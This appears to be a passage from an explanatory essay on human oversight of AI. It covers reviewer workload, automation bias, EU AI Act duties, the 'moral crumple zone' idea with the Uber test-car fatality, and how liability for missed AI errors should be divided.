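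The reviewer who corrects seven wrong letters today will have ten more to find tomorrow if nobody asks why they were wrong. If engineers use her corrections to halve the AI's fault rate, an average of only 1.5 wrong letters a day will get past her instead of three, even though she still catches the same share.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for human oversight with at least three layers. In real time, someone such as an insurance reviewer corrects or stops individual outputs. At the systemic level, people look for patterns across many outputs and change the AI or how staff use it. Compliance staff check that the organisation meets its legal duties. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a person clicking "approve" is not enough to make it effective.

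They propose a framework but have not tested it. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies are also mainly proposals drawn from earlier research, and include planted errors, breaks, job rotation and regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers need such support because "oversight degrades the overseer", which applies Bainbridge's warning about lost skill to the oversight of AI agents. The evidence that oversight has this effect is suggestive, and the study of Polish colonoscopies is disputed.

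Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measuring the reviewers, for example by looking for people who approve work faster and faster without rejecting more of it. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may adapt to whatever their employer measures. A reviewer who knows the company times her could leave each letter open for 29 seconds while thinking about something else.

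Review work also has to be bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. This is probably a better use of their time, as long as the AI's errors occur where people expect them.

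### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

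The Act also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a psychological bias. They see a mismatch in how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's offices, where someone else sets the workload and deadlines.

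Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate AI's answers critically, and they still did worse when its advice was wrong. If the insurance company put a warning about automation bias at the top of every screen, its reviewer could still have only 29 seconds per letter. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty will be hard to enforce, because a court would have to establish that someone relied too much on the machine, often in cases with no agreed right answer. They suggest that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

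These duties do not apply yet, because a regulation published in summer 2026 postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that most of them ask people to do something they cannot reliably do. He thinks such policies can make things worse, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, give evidence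 that its proposed form of oversight works, and put both to public review.

Green's test would require the insurance company to run a trial with planted faults before sending the first real letter. The company would then have to defend sending three wrong letters a day, instead of promising that a human reads them all. The test could also keep out useful systems. If the claims staff had been making 20 wrong decisions a day before the company used AI, three would be a great improvement.

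### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators, although their instruments had misled them.

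In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had a television programme streaming on her phone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charges. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

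The driver was partly to blame, since her whole job was to watch the road and she had looked away. But people are bad at watching the road for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself, and Uber had given her that task. Some months earlier, it had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. Her conviction may discourage other safety drivers from using their phones, but it does not bring back the second employee or improve the software.

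Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use an algorithm to assess children at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule it and a child comes to harm, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Doctors face a related problem, and *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) cautions against relying on their watchfulness to make medical AI safe.

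### Who should pay for a missed fault?

The strongest argument for making companies liable is that they control most of the remedies. Suppose each wrong letter causes $1,000 of harm, and an automatic check that costs $500 a day would reduce wrong letters from three a day to one. The company ought to buy the check, since it would prevent $2,000 of harm a day, and it will if it has to pay for that harm. But if reviewers have to pay instead, they have a good reason to want the check but can't install it, while the company saves $500 a day by doing nothing, unless its reviewers can demand higher wages for taking the risk.

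The evidence on workplace safety gives this argument some support, because inspectors who could fine firms reduced injuries. The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging, because studies disagreed about whether hospitals prevented more of the preventable complications that Medicare stopped paying for. A company that expects to pay for wrong letters may also discourage staff from recording them.

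Other remedies depend on developers, since only they can change how the AI model works. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm from a defective system even if it had not been careless. The argument for this is that developers would have to count that harm among their own costs. Htin prefers liability for negligence because he thinks strict liability would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source projects, whose developers cannot control what others do with their work.

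He would instead give deployers a duty to design jobs that people can do, and developers a duty to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to keep monitoring the systems and report serious failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised safety standard. This presumption would spare victims the nearly impossible task of finding the fault inside an AI model. But a developer could follow every step of a standard and still sell a system that nobody can supervise.

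Defenders of personal liability can reply that a company cannot see whether its reviewer reads the work or just clicks "approve". Some approvals are plain violations, such as when a lawyer signs a brief without reading the cases it cites. In Skitka's flying task, the students who had to answer for their decisions checked the machine more carefully. Personal liability can also help a reviewer resist pressure from her employer. If an engineer and her manager both know that she could lose her licence for approving an unsafe design, she has a good reason to refuse when the manager wants it approved by Friday.

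This reply justifies punishing people who approve work without looking, but not punishing everyone who misses a fault. Faas and colleagues describe four things that, according to Sarah Sterz and colleagues, a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which tiredness can weaken), and the intention to do the job properly. A penalty mainly affects intention. If the company has given its reviewer too little time or no authority to stop a letter, she will fail however much she fears the consequences.

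The outcome is also a poor guide to who deserves a penalty. A careful reviewer who misses three wrong letters a day will miss about 660 in a year of 220 working days. If each miss were grounds for dismissal, the company would soon have to dismiss every careful reviewer it employed. A reviewer's conduct is a better guide. If she approves 1,000 letters in twenty minutes, or just over a second each, the company does not need a customer complaint to know that she is not checking them properly.
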